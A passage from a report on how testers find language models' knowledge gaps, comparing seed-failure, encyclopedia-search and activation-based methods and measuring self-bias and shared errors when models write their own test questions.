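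The same set-up could measure how much pretending not to know a topic differs from not knowing it. The tester would choose an older subsidy that the model knows well, matched as closely as possible to the new one, and tell the model to pretend it has never heard of the older one. If the model's questions cover 10 facts about the old subsidy and only 6 about the new one, it probably used what it already knew to ask about the extra 4. The results for one pair of documents could differ for other reasons, so the tester would need many pairs.

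Some of the model's questions will match no fact. Most of these will probably be irrelevant, but a question like "What happens to the subsidy if I sell the house?" might match nothing because the people who wrote the scheme forgot to cover it. The scoring gives no credit for that question, so someone who knows about subsidies should read the unmatched questions before the tester discards them.

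## Giving the model known failures or outside material to start from

In the tests described so far, the model had little more than an instruction, a statement or an example of earlier play to work from. A tester can help by showing the model errors that someone has already found, called seed failures, and asking for similar questions. The tester can also search outside material, such as an encyclopedia, for questions the model gets wrong, instead of relying on the model to identify its own gaps.

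### From 189 failures to 1,835 questions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, took the seed-failure approach with GPT-4. Their procedure, Self-Challenge, has six steps:

1. The researchers collected 189 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, along with the correct answers. The questions came from papers about model failures, from social media and from the researchers' own use.
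2. GPT-4 read the questions with its wrong answers and the right ones, and explained why each question had led to an error. It then summarised the explanations as 14 patterns, each with advice on writing more questions of that kind.
3. For each pattern, GPT-4 wrote 40 new questions, ten on each of four subjects. It then answered them with only the question in its prompt, and people noted which answers were wrong.
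4. GPT-4 read these notes and rewrote the patterns. The researchers ran steps 3 and 4 twice, dropping any pattern if GPT-4 consistently got more than half of its questions right. Eight patterns remained.
5. GPT-4 wrote ten questions for every combination of the eight patterns and 30 randomly chosen Wikipedia titles, which made 2,400. The researchers removed 565 that strayed from the pattern or allowed many different answers, leaving 1,835.
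6. Four people marked GPT-4's answers and corrected them where necessary to produce an answer key.

GPT-4 answered 44.96% of the questions correctly, so its hit rate was about 55%. This varied a lot between patterns.

| Pattern | Questions | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing or sorting text by several rules** | 271 | 90.8% |
| **Counting or picking out words and letters** | 232 | 77.6% |
| **Facts tied to a particular date** | 217 | 61.8% |
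| **Unusual tasks with several steps** | 230 | 58.3% |
| **Grammar of long sentences** | 256 | 42.6% |
| **Less-known facts about well-known subjects** | 221 | 34.4% |
| **Things that don't exist** | 179 | 32.4% |
| **Logic puzzles and paradoxes** | 229 | 31.9% |

The top two patterns make up 27% of the questions but 42% of the failures. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to the way models receive text, as tokens rather than single letters. As with the prime numbers earlier, failing these questions shows a limit in processing rather than a missing fact. The dated questions, such as which rock band the musician Ray Cooper toured with in the autumn of 1989, come closer to the gaps a tester usually hopes to find.

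The annotators marked strictly, which probably raised the hit rate on counting. GPT-4 correctly said that three words in a sentence about Henrik Lundqvist end in "s", but the annotators marked the answer wrong because it listed "Lundqvist" as one of them.

The patterns in the last four rows of the table passed the researchers' test for keeping a pattern when tried on small sets of questions about four subjects. On 30 new subjects, GPT-4 got more than half of the questions right, so the same patterns would have failed that test. A tester who selects patterns by hit rate should therefore measure the final hit rate on new questions, as Chen and colleagues did.

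### How much GPT-4 found by itself

In Chen and colleagues' study, people supplied the seed failures and their correct answers, chose the subjects, told GPT-4 which of its new questions had worked, and threw out six of the 14 patterns. The paper's conclusion that models can "autonomously identify their inherent flaws" therefore overstates GPT-4's part.

The seeds also contained much of what GPT-4 "found". One seed was a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Someone says they are not a knight, and the question asks what they are. (Neither a knight nor a knave could say this.) The same puzzle appears in the final description of the logic pattern. Other seeds were word-sorting tasks, and sorting words is part of the pattern with the highest hit rate.

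GPT-4 made the seeds more useful. Its first description of the text pattern suggested sorting words alphabetically. Its final description recommended avoiding such simple tasks and combining several rules, such as sorting by length as well as by letter. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested could not predict where their own answers would change, but GPT-4 didn't have to, because people showed it which questions it had got right and wrong.

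The experiment doesn't show how much the seeds helped. In the tests by Ezra and colleagues, models that saw no failures wrote questions like "What is the capital of France?", but those were different models with a different prompt. A proper test would run Self-Challenge with and without the seeds, and also have people write questions from the same seeds.

Llama 3 70B did worse at the same task. It produced 19 patterns, but most were already covered by GPT-4's, and none dealt with counting, logic or changing text. Even after the researchers refined its pattern about things that don't exist, Llama could not write questions that made it invent facts about them. Yet it failed 56% of the questions GPT-4 had written on the same pattern, which shows that it had a weakness its own questions did not expose.

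If GPT-4 had found weaknesses particular to itself, some other models should have done better than GPT-4 on its questions. All of them did worse:

| Model | Correct, marked by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 47.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 31.7% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 28.9% |
| **Claude 3 Sonnet** | 24.5% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 23.3% |

People marked GPT-4's answers, while GPT-4 marked the other models' answers by comparing them with the answer key. Marking GPT-4's answers the same way raised its score by less than three points, so the change of marker doesn't explain the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But GPT-4 may have marked its own answers more leniently, and the key consisted largely of GPT-4's answers with corrections, so the true gap could be smaller.

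The questions seem hard for language models of that period in general. The study had no matched comparison questions, so it can't measure lift.

### Searching where errors have turned up before

Researchers were looking for confident errors before chatbots existed. In *Beat the Machine*, described earlier, people had to think of where a classifier might fail and then find an example. Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into a search that needs much less imagination, because an algorithm picks the cases to check and people only supply the correct labels. The researchers call whoever supplies the labels the oracle.

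The two-stage search starts with a pool of cases that the classifier has confidently given the same label, such as every picture it labels a cat with confidence above 65%.

The algorithm first divides the pool into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. If the training pictures included no white dogs, the classifier's mistakes about white dogs should end up close together. Each group comes with a short description of what its members share, so a developer can see what kind of case leads to mistakes.

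The algorithm then decides which group to sample from next. It has to balance exploiting a group that has already produced errors against exploring groups it has hardly checked. This is known as a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A standard solution gives each group $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e_i}{n_i} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

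where $e_i$ is the number of errors found in the group, $n_i$ is the number of cases checked there, and $n$ is the number checked in all groups. The algorithm takes its next case from the group with the highest score.

Suppose there are two groups. Checking 20 cases in group A has revealed 6 errors, and checking 4 in group B has revealed 1. The scores are

$$0.30 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 24}{20}} \approx 0.86, \qquad 0.25 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 24}{4}} \approx 1.51.$$

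The algorithm picks B, even though A has the higher error rate so far, because four cases are too few to estimate B's error rate reliably. If the next 16 cases from B contain only one error, B's score falls below A's and the search goes back to A.

Lakkaraju and colleagues changed this formula by subtracting a penalty for each label and giving old results less weight as a group's unchecked cases ran out. If a group had 80 unchecked cases when the algorithm found an error and has 40 now, that error counts half as much. Without the second change, the search would keep returning to a group after finding most of the errors in it.

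They tried the method on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, split equally between training and testing. In the training set, all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The algorithm could request labels for a fifth of the pool. It soon concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the classifier had never seen, and mostly skipped white cats. It came closer to the best possible search than random checking did, and it also beat checking the lowest-confidence cases first.

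The method relies on errors being clustered. If they are scattered evenly, or if the recorded features can't distinguish them from correct answers, it does no better than picking at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge this, but their tests suited the method. In three of the four collections, they created the errors by removing particular groups from the training data. In the fourth, which was more natural, they trained a classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. An existing bandit algorithm choosing between the same groups did slightly better than theirs on that collection.

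### Searching an encyclopedia

A cat-and-dog classifier has an obvious pool of cases to search, but a language model can face any question at all. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used Wikipedia as the pool. Their copy had 7.1 million pages and 28.8 million paragraphs, far too many to test one by one. Their method, stochastic error ascent, starts at random and moves towards subjects on which the model has already failed:

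1. The program picks 40 paragraphs at random from 13 broad categories.
2. GPT-4o turns each paragraph into 25 multiple-choice questions with answers, including rewordings of the same question. The rewordings reduce the risk of blaming a lack of knowledge for an error that came from the wording.
3. The model under test answers them. If it gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".
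4. The program looks for pages similar to the source errors, then for the most similar paragraphs within those pages. It compares texts by turning each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
5. It picks 40 of these paragraphs at random and goes back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The program also keeps track of which source errors led to which later paragraphs. It drops a source error $p$ when the paragraphs it led to, directly or indirectly, turn out to be too easy. Their average error rate is

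$$\pi(p) = \frac{1}{|D(p)|}\sum_{v \in D(p)} T_v,$$

where $D(p)$ is the set of those paragraphs and $T_v$ is the share of questions on paragraph $v$ that the model got wrong. Suppose a paragraph about an obscure opera led to three others, with error rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.37, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the program stops looking for paragraphs similar to the one about the opera.

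Song and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A run of 20 rounds used 20,000 questions, which cost about $30 per model to write. Answering them cost between $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning even for multiple-choice questions. At these prices, a tester can afford to ask many questions that reveal nothing.

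The researchers compared their method, stochastic error ascent, with AutoBencher, which also builds questions from Wikipedia but starts from a topic. With the same number of questions, the models got an average of 38% wrong with stochastic error ascent and 30% with AutoBencher. For four of the models, the researchers also ran a version that picked new paragraphs at random in each round. The full method's overall error rate rose as the search went on, but the random version's barely did. The random version is a useful baseline because it used the same source and question writer and differed only in how it chose paragraphs. The difference in error rates isn't quite a lift, because the random paragraphs didn't match the others in topic or apparent difficulty.

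Five students checked 1,000 questions against the paragraphs and found every answer present and correct. This makes the answer key much more reliable than one a model writes from memory. However, the check doesn't show that every question made sense without the paragraph. For example, a question about "the second tournament" may be clear to someone reading the paragraph but impossible to answer in a fresh session without it.

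### Comparing the search with a model's own ideas

Song and colleagues also compared their method with Automated Capability Discovery, which is closer to a self-generated probe. One model proposes tasks using its existing knowledge instead of an outside source, and the same model or another one attempts them. The aim is to find surprising successes as well as failures.

Song and colleagues compared stochastic error ascent with Automated Capability Discovery, giving both the same budget and using GPT-4o to propose the tasks for Automated Capability Discovery. They report that stochastic error ascent found about 41 times as many errors, at 1/599 of the cost per error. They think a model working only from its own knowledge needs a much larger budget to reach the subjects where errors are common.

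That may be right, but the two methods' errors were counted differently. The researchers counted failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery and source errors for their own method, where a source error is a paragraph with at least 13 wrong answers out of 25. Comparing these counts understates the lead of stochastic error ascent in single wrong answers. It could also greatly overstate the lead in types of failure, because the search is designed to find paragraphs similar to those it already has, so forty paragraphs about minor operas might all reveal one weakness.

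The search may also never find a particular gap if none of the 40 paragraphs it starts from is near it. Song and colleagues tried to widen the search by training a small model to predict which questions would cause errors, but its predictions were less than 70% accurate.

### Combining seeds, search and checked answers

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. It starts with benchmark questions that the model under test got wrong. A second model, usually GPT-5.2, writes new questions based on them, and can search the web and run Python code to work out the answers. The second model can therefore write questions it couldn't answer without these tools, which removes one reason for writing easy ones.

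The program grows a tree of questions, each written with an earlier one in view. It uses two kinds of step:

- **Macro steps** look for new topics. The program groups the existing questions by subject, shows the writer one typical question from each group, and asks for something different.
- **Micro steps** stay on the same topic and change details such as a name or a number, to see whether the failure happens again.

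The program chooses between them, and picks which question to build on, using a score like the one for the slot machines above. The score gives more weight to questions that led to more failures and to those the program has rarely tried.

Each model received 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. The results below are for five of the twelve models, all from 2024 and 2025, on questions written by GPT-5.2. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam described earlier, MBPP is a set of short programming tasks, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

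| Model | MMLU | MBPP | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 86% | 90% | 78% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 68% | 62% | 54% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 47% | 39% | 39% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 36% | 46% | 43% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 36% | 32% | 40% |

These are the percentages of new questions that each model got wrong. They aren't hit rates as defined here, because another model wrote the questions. They also don't measure how good each model is, because the program kept steering towards that model's failures.

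On Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM also produced a higher error rate than two earlier methods. Its error rate across the five benchmarks was 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR. AutoDetect asks a model to summarise low-scoring answers as topics and write harder questions about them. PAIR is designed to get around a model's safety training, so it was unlikely to do well here.

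The questions cost less than $0.10 each on average, or less than $50 for the 500 put to each model. That is much more than the fraction of a cent per question in stochastic error ascent, mainly because the model that writes the questions uses tools and another model judges the answers.

### Counting failure types

Huang and colleagues look for "failure modes", which are close to what this report calls failure types. GPT-5.2 describes the error in each wrong answer. A program then groups the failures by both question and error, so two chemistry questions can be in different groups if the model made different kinds of error. The program leaves out failures that don't fit any group.

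A model then writes a description of each group, based on a few typical failures and some at the edge of the group, which are paired with similar questions that the model under test got right. Suppose the model under test fails to convert ounces to grams but converts miles to kilometres correctly. Without the miles example, the model writing the description might write that the other can't convert units.

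For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the program sorted failures on the original benchmarks into 2 groups and the failures ProbeLLM found into 11. For DeepSeek V3.2, it made 4 and 10 groups. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that ProbeLLM reveals more kinds of weakness. Human checks give the groups some support. When five annotators saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked the odd one out 93% of the time.

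The number of groups can also rise because micro steps produce small variations on the same question, which sit close together whether or not the model has a general weakness there. A group of 11 failures might be mostly one question with different numbers. The share of failures that don't fit any group ranges from about 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These could be faulty questions or isolated mistakes, but some may be the first sign of a failure type that the program hasn't explored yet.

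Comparisons between old and new models have a similar problem. ProbeLLM found 16 groups of failures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 5 for GPT-5.2, while the average error rate fell from 75% to 29%. A model that fails less often on the same number of questions leaves fewer failures to group. GPT-5.2 may well have fewer kinds of weakness, but a fair comparison would group the same number of failures from each model.

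### When a failure belongs to the question

The annotators judged about 94% of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct, so roughly 6% were wrong or doubtful. These errors matter little for a weak model but a lot for a strong one, because a model that answers correctly will usually disagree with a wrong answer key.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 failed an average of 32% of them. If 6% of the questions had wrong answers in the key and GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on all of them, nearly a fifth of its failures would come from the writer's mistakes. This is a rough estimate, because the annotators didn't check that set of questions.

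Another result suggests the same thing. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the failure rate rose for all four models tested, including from 31% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32% to 46% for GPT-5.2. Llama, the older and weaker model, may be better at finding hard questions, but a simpler explanation is that it wrote more faulty ones. Huang and colleagues don't report a human check for each question writer separately, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

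As models improve, a tester has to spend more effort checking the questions. If a model fails 2% of the good questions and 6% of the questions are faulty, most of its apparent failures will come from the faulty questions.

### Looking for weak concepts inside the model

These methods all compare questions or their answers to find weaknesses. The competency-gap method, from December 2025, instead examines the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a mixture of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features respond to a recognizable concept, such as rivers or rental contracts.

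The method runs the model on existing benchmarks and looks for features that tend to be active when it does badly. In simplified form, the score for a concept $c$ is an average over the questions $q$,

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{\sum_q a_c(q)\,s(q)}{\sum_q a_c(q)},$$

where $a_c(q)$ is how strongly the feature responds and $s(q)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the feature for rivers responds to three questions with strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the model gets only the first one wrong. The score is $0.7/1.6 \approx 0.44$, even though the model got two of the three right.

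A low score doesn't prove that the concept caused the errors. Questions about rivers may simply be harder, or may often ask for small towns too.

The same features can reveal gaps in the benchmarks. If the model has a feature for rental contracts and no benchmark question activates it, the benchmarks don't test that concept. Testers can find such gaps without asking the model to name them. But they can't find concepts the model never learned this way, because it would have no features for them. The method also requires access to the activations, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only reach through a chat window.

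### What each method can reach

The methods differ most in what they take from outside the model, which largely determines what they can find. The last column is partly inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Outside help | What it finds | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beat the Machine** | People who look for errors | Confident errors | Payment to the searchers | Errors nobody thinks of looking for |
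| **Guided exploration** | A pool of cases, correct labels | Groups of confident errors | Labels for a fifth of the pool | Scattered errors, cases outside the pool |
| **Self-Challenge** | Seed failures, human feedback and marking | More failures like the seeds | About $1.40 per question for annotators | Failure types absent from the seeds |
| **Automated Capability Discovery** | A starting task | Surprising successes and failures | 599 times that of stochastic error ascent per error, by one estimate | Tasks the proposing model doesn't think of |
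| **Stochastic error ascent** | Wikipedia, a question writer | Wrong answers about facts | About $29 to $77 for 20,000 questions | Gaps far from the first errors, facts not in Wikipedia |
| **ProbeLLM** | Benchmark questions, web search, Python | Groups of similar failures | Less than $0.10 per question | Questions without a definite answer |
| **Competency-gap method** | Benchmarks, a sparse autoencoder | Weak or untested concepts | A benchmark run and a trained autoencoder | Concepts the model never learned |

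Only *Beat the Machine* and guided exploration were designed to find confident errors. Self-Challenge, stochastic error ascent and ProbeLLM count wrong answers without reporting the model's confidence, so their totals may include questions on which the model would have expressed doubt. A tester could easily fix this by asking the model for a confidence figure after each answer, as Şenol and colleagues did.

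Unconceived questions are harder to catch. Stochastic error ascent draws paragraphs from an encyclopedia, so it can bring up a subject that no tester would have chosen, but it keeps only the subjects where the model gives wrong answers. In the earlier example, the model knew that many leases forbid subletting but failed to mention it. If stochastic error ascent or another method that looks for wrong answers asked about this directly, it would record a correct answer and move on. To catch the omission, a tester would have to compare what the model raises by itself with an outside list, as in the heat-pump subsidy test.

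### Self-written and outside questions side by side

None of these studies compares questions that a model wrote about its own likely failures with outside questions under the same conditions. Song and colleagues come closest, but they counted different kinds of error for the two methods. GPT-4o also proposed the Automated Capability Discovery tasks for every model, so the tasks were self-written only when GPT-4o was the model being tested. Even then, the tasks were meant to reveal surprising successes too, not just the model's own weak spots.

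A direct comparison would be fairly simple. The tester could choose 20 topics and ask the model for ten questions on each that it predicts it will get wrong. A person or another model would write a second set of 200 questions from documents on the same topics. Both sets would need the same format and answer checks, and the model would answer all the questions in fresh sessions.

A set with a higher hit rate may not reveal more types of failure. If the self-written set had a hit rate of 30% and the outside set 20%, the extra failures might all be letter puzzles. The tester should therefore also sort the failures from both sets together, without knowing which set each came from, and count the types that appear in only one set. A set with a lower hit rate would still be worth having if it revealed types that the other missed.

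## Bias and sameness in questions a model writes

A model may find its own questions easier than someone else's, even when the topics, format and answer checks are the same. In the SKATE tournament, four of the six models did relatively best on questions they had written. This advantage, called self-bias, makes the model that wrote the questions look too good in a comparison between models. It also lowers the hit rate in a search for gaps, so a model may have more weaknesses than its own questions reveal.

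### Three models that each ranked themselves first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured self-bias in translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They mainly used Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages that offer models relatively little text to learn from. The procedure for each language was:

1. One model wrote 200 texts in the language, each with an English translation. The prompts varied the topic, length and style.
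2. All three models translated the texts into English, seeing only the original.
3. The model that had written the texts scored every translation from 1 to 6.
4. The researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them.

If $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the test that model $o$ wrote and marked, and $M$ is the set of models, then

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}.$$

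A negative score means a model ranks better on its own test than on the others' tests. The table shows the average ranks over the four languages. They are all below 2, so ties must have been common.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

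Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others, which gives it a self-bias of

$$1.123 - \frac{1.564 + 1.782}{2} = -0.550.$$

The scores for Gemini and GPT-4.1 were -0.261 and -0.294. The one exception among the individual languages was Gemini on Kurdish, with a self-bias of about zero.

The formula uses the other models' tests as a stand-in for the truth, and those tests are biased too. A perfectly fair model would still get a negative score if the other two models ranked it too low on their tests.

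### Writing the test and marking it

A model can favour itself through the texts it writes or through the marks it gives. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the writing alone by having MetricX, a separate translation-scoring program, mark the translations. They measured the effect of the marking alone by having the models mark translations of human-written texts.

| Self-bias from | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
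|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing alone** | -0.124 | -0.239 | -0.093 |
| **Marking alone** | -0.302 | -0.443 | -0.303 |
| **Both** | -0.261 | -0.294 | -0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the evidence for this comes mostly from Claude. All three models showed more bias when they both wrote and marked than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more bias when they only marked. The researchers warn that the marking-only results aren't directly comparable with the others because they come from different texts.

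Marking had a larger effect than writing for every model. Using an outside answer key with a self-generated probe avoids the marking bias, which for Claude would leave only the writing effect of -0.093.

### Why a model's own texts suit it

One possible reason is that a model avoids texts it can't translate when it also has to supply the translation. Xu and colleagues asked models to write texts with and without a translation, then compared how well models translated them, using MetricX scores, where lower is better. Asking for the translation improved the score for every model that wrote texts, in both Bemba and Aymara. The score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73, but the score for Claude's fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. The researchers don't report the scores of the model that wrote the texts separately from those of the other models, so the texts may have become easier for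 all the models.

This fits the earlier suspicion about "What is the capital of France?", so a tester should ask the model only for questions and get the answers from another source.

Leaving out the translation didn't remove self-bias, though. On Bemba, Gemini's score moved closer to zero, from -0.591 to -0.515, but GPT-4.1's moved further from it, from -0.202 to -0.253, as did Claude's, from -0.617 to -0.763. So supplying the answer seems to make a test easier, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason the test favours its writer.

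The other reason Xu and colleagues propose is that each model repeats its own patterns. They compared every text with the five most similar texts by the same model, including texts on other topics, and with the five most similar by each of the other models. They measured overlap in short sequences of characters, on a scale from 0 to 100. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 against its own texts and about 32 against those of other models. The prompts specified dozens of topics and 18 styles, but this didn't prevent the repetition.

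Some of the texts were badly repetitive, and about 22% of Gemini's contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated a single word over and over, and Gemini translated it into a normal sentence ending in "various other activities". Xu and colleagues suggest that such repairs help a model on its own test. They can't explain much of the advantage, because Gemini kept the repetition when translating 90% of its repetitive Aymara texts, compared with 94% for each of the other two models.

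Choosing more varied texts reduced self-bias. The researchers compared the quarter of each model's texts that most resembled its other texts with the quarter that least resembled them. With MetricX marking, self-bias went from -0.205 in the most similar quarter to 0.045 in the least similar for Claude, from -0.296 to -0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from -0.240 to -0.170 for Gemini. A tester could similarly request four times as many questions as needed and keep the most varied.

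### From translation to knowledge questions

Most self-generated probes would probably be in English, where Xu and colleagues found much less self-bias. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, every bias score was between -0.15 and 0.15. When they wrote English prompts for a chatbot and marked the replies, Gemini and Claude scored close to zero, although GPT-4.1 scored -0.205. The researchers think a model relies on a few patterns mainly in languages it knows poorly.

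By analogy, a model might fall back on a few patterns when it writes about a subject it knows poorly, such as small towns. That is a guess, since the study didn't vary how well the models knew the subject.

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models favour themselves when they write maths and knowledge questions. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote questions with answers. To compare tests of different difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus its ratio on a test written by people, so a positive number here means that the model favours itself.

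The average self-bias was 0.103 for maths and 0.058 for the knowledge questions. If the reference models average 50%, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about 5 percentage points to the writer's score. Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible sources of the bias separately.

| Source of self-bias | How they isolated it | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers in the key** | People's questions, with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
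| **Choice of subject** | The model's questions, reworded and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| **Style** | People's questions, reworded by the model | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the three sources added together. That sum is larger than the measured self-bias, so the sources probably overlap.

To see why the answer key matters so much, suppose a model names the wrong river for a small town 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Against ground truth, it scores 30%. If its answer from one session becomes the key for another, the two answers match with probability

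$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

If a model is graded against an answer key it wrote itself, it can name the same wrong river every time and still score 100%. The key therefore hides the model's most consistent confident errors.

### What the remedies achieve

Yuan and colleagues tried a remedy for each source. The models pooled their lists of topics, reworded one another's questions, and reconsidered their answers after seeing one another's. The researchers then mixed questions from several writers into one test. In the final version, they gave more weight to writers whose tests gave results similar to the whole mixture's. The table shows the average self-bias over many random choices of models.

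| Remedies | Maths | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.121 | 0.080 |
| **Pooled topics, rewording and revised answers** | 0.100 | 0.052 |
| **The same, with writers mixed equally** | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| **The same, with writers weighted** | 0.014 | 0.001 |

Mixing the writers reduced self-bias the most, but much of that reduction may be dilution. With three writers, only a third of the questions come from the model being tested, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033 even if nothing else changes. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031, so the model could still have its full advantage on the questions it wrote.

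The mixed tests were better for ranking models. Across all the tasks and methods tried, the average correlation with results on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. A tester looking for gaps needs correct answers to individual questions, and the answer keys improved only slightly. On maths, o3-mini judged 87.7% of the keys' answers correct before the remedies and 89.2% afterwards.

### Whether a second model writes different questions

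The tester could have a second model write all the questions. Little would probably be lost, because models predict their own failures no better than other models can. But the second model is only useful if it asks about different things than the first would.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that models tend to write similar responses to open-ended requests. They gave 25 models 100 such requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. A program scored how similar two responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto.

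An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is little evidence that they had the same ideas. Unrelated responses scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that any two responses to the same request share a topic and a format. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, even responses with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of about 0.7.

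Some sameness remains after this correction. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so if given the same request.

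Changing the prompt helped a little. One version told the model to work out what most language models would write and then write something else. Among responses with an identifiable idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest versions, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase. If question lists behave the same way, a new prompt may produce many new wordings but few new subjects, so a tester should count the subjects.

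### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

A second model that shares a false belief with the first can still write a useful question about that belief. But if it also supplies the answers, the shared error will count as correct, as in the Marbles game.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

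Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the key for the others. This raised the scores of less accurate models, because the key contained some of the same errors, and lowered those of more accurate models, because the key was wrong on some questions they got right. A tester who uses an older model to write the key for a newer one could mark many correct answers wrong.

Newer measurements mostly find shared errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looked at models judging which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. Choosing a model from a different company may therefore matter less than choosing a different class of model.

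Even a large group of models can all fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, though a wrong answer in the key would produce the same result. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions on obscure facts about writing systems.

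A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Some pairs of models share few errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini models across 62 tasks, while several other models had correlations of about 0.90 with one another. A tester can't easily identify such a pair from the models' open-ended responses, and has to compare their answers to questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found that, among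 38 models, pairs whose open-ended responses differed most in meaning shared wrong answers about as often as pairs whose responses differed least.

A second model is still likely to add more than another run of the first. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two estimates correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models.

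### Checks for a self-written list

These results suggest which bias each check on a self-generated probe can remove. The table is inferred from them, since none of the studies tested all five checks together.

| Check | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh sessions** | Hints from the model's earlier answer or its remark that a question is a trap | Familiar subjects and style |
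| **Independent ground truth** | Credit for repeating its own errors, and lenient self-marking | Questions that are too easy |
| **Removal of ill-posed questions** | False failures on questions without a clear answer | Errors in the answer key |
| **Matched comparison questions** | Failures due only to topic or general difficulty | Self-bias, if someone else wrote the comparison questions |
| **Several question writers** | Dependence on one writer's habits and favourite subjects | Gaps that no writer thinks of |

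The tester should remove ill-posed questions before seeing the model's answers. A tester who has already seen them may look for faults only in the questions the model failed, or keep a bad question because it produced an interesting error. The same rules should apply to the comparison questions.

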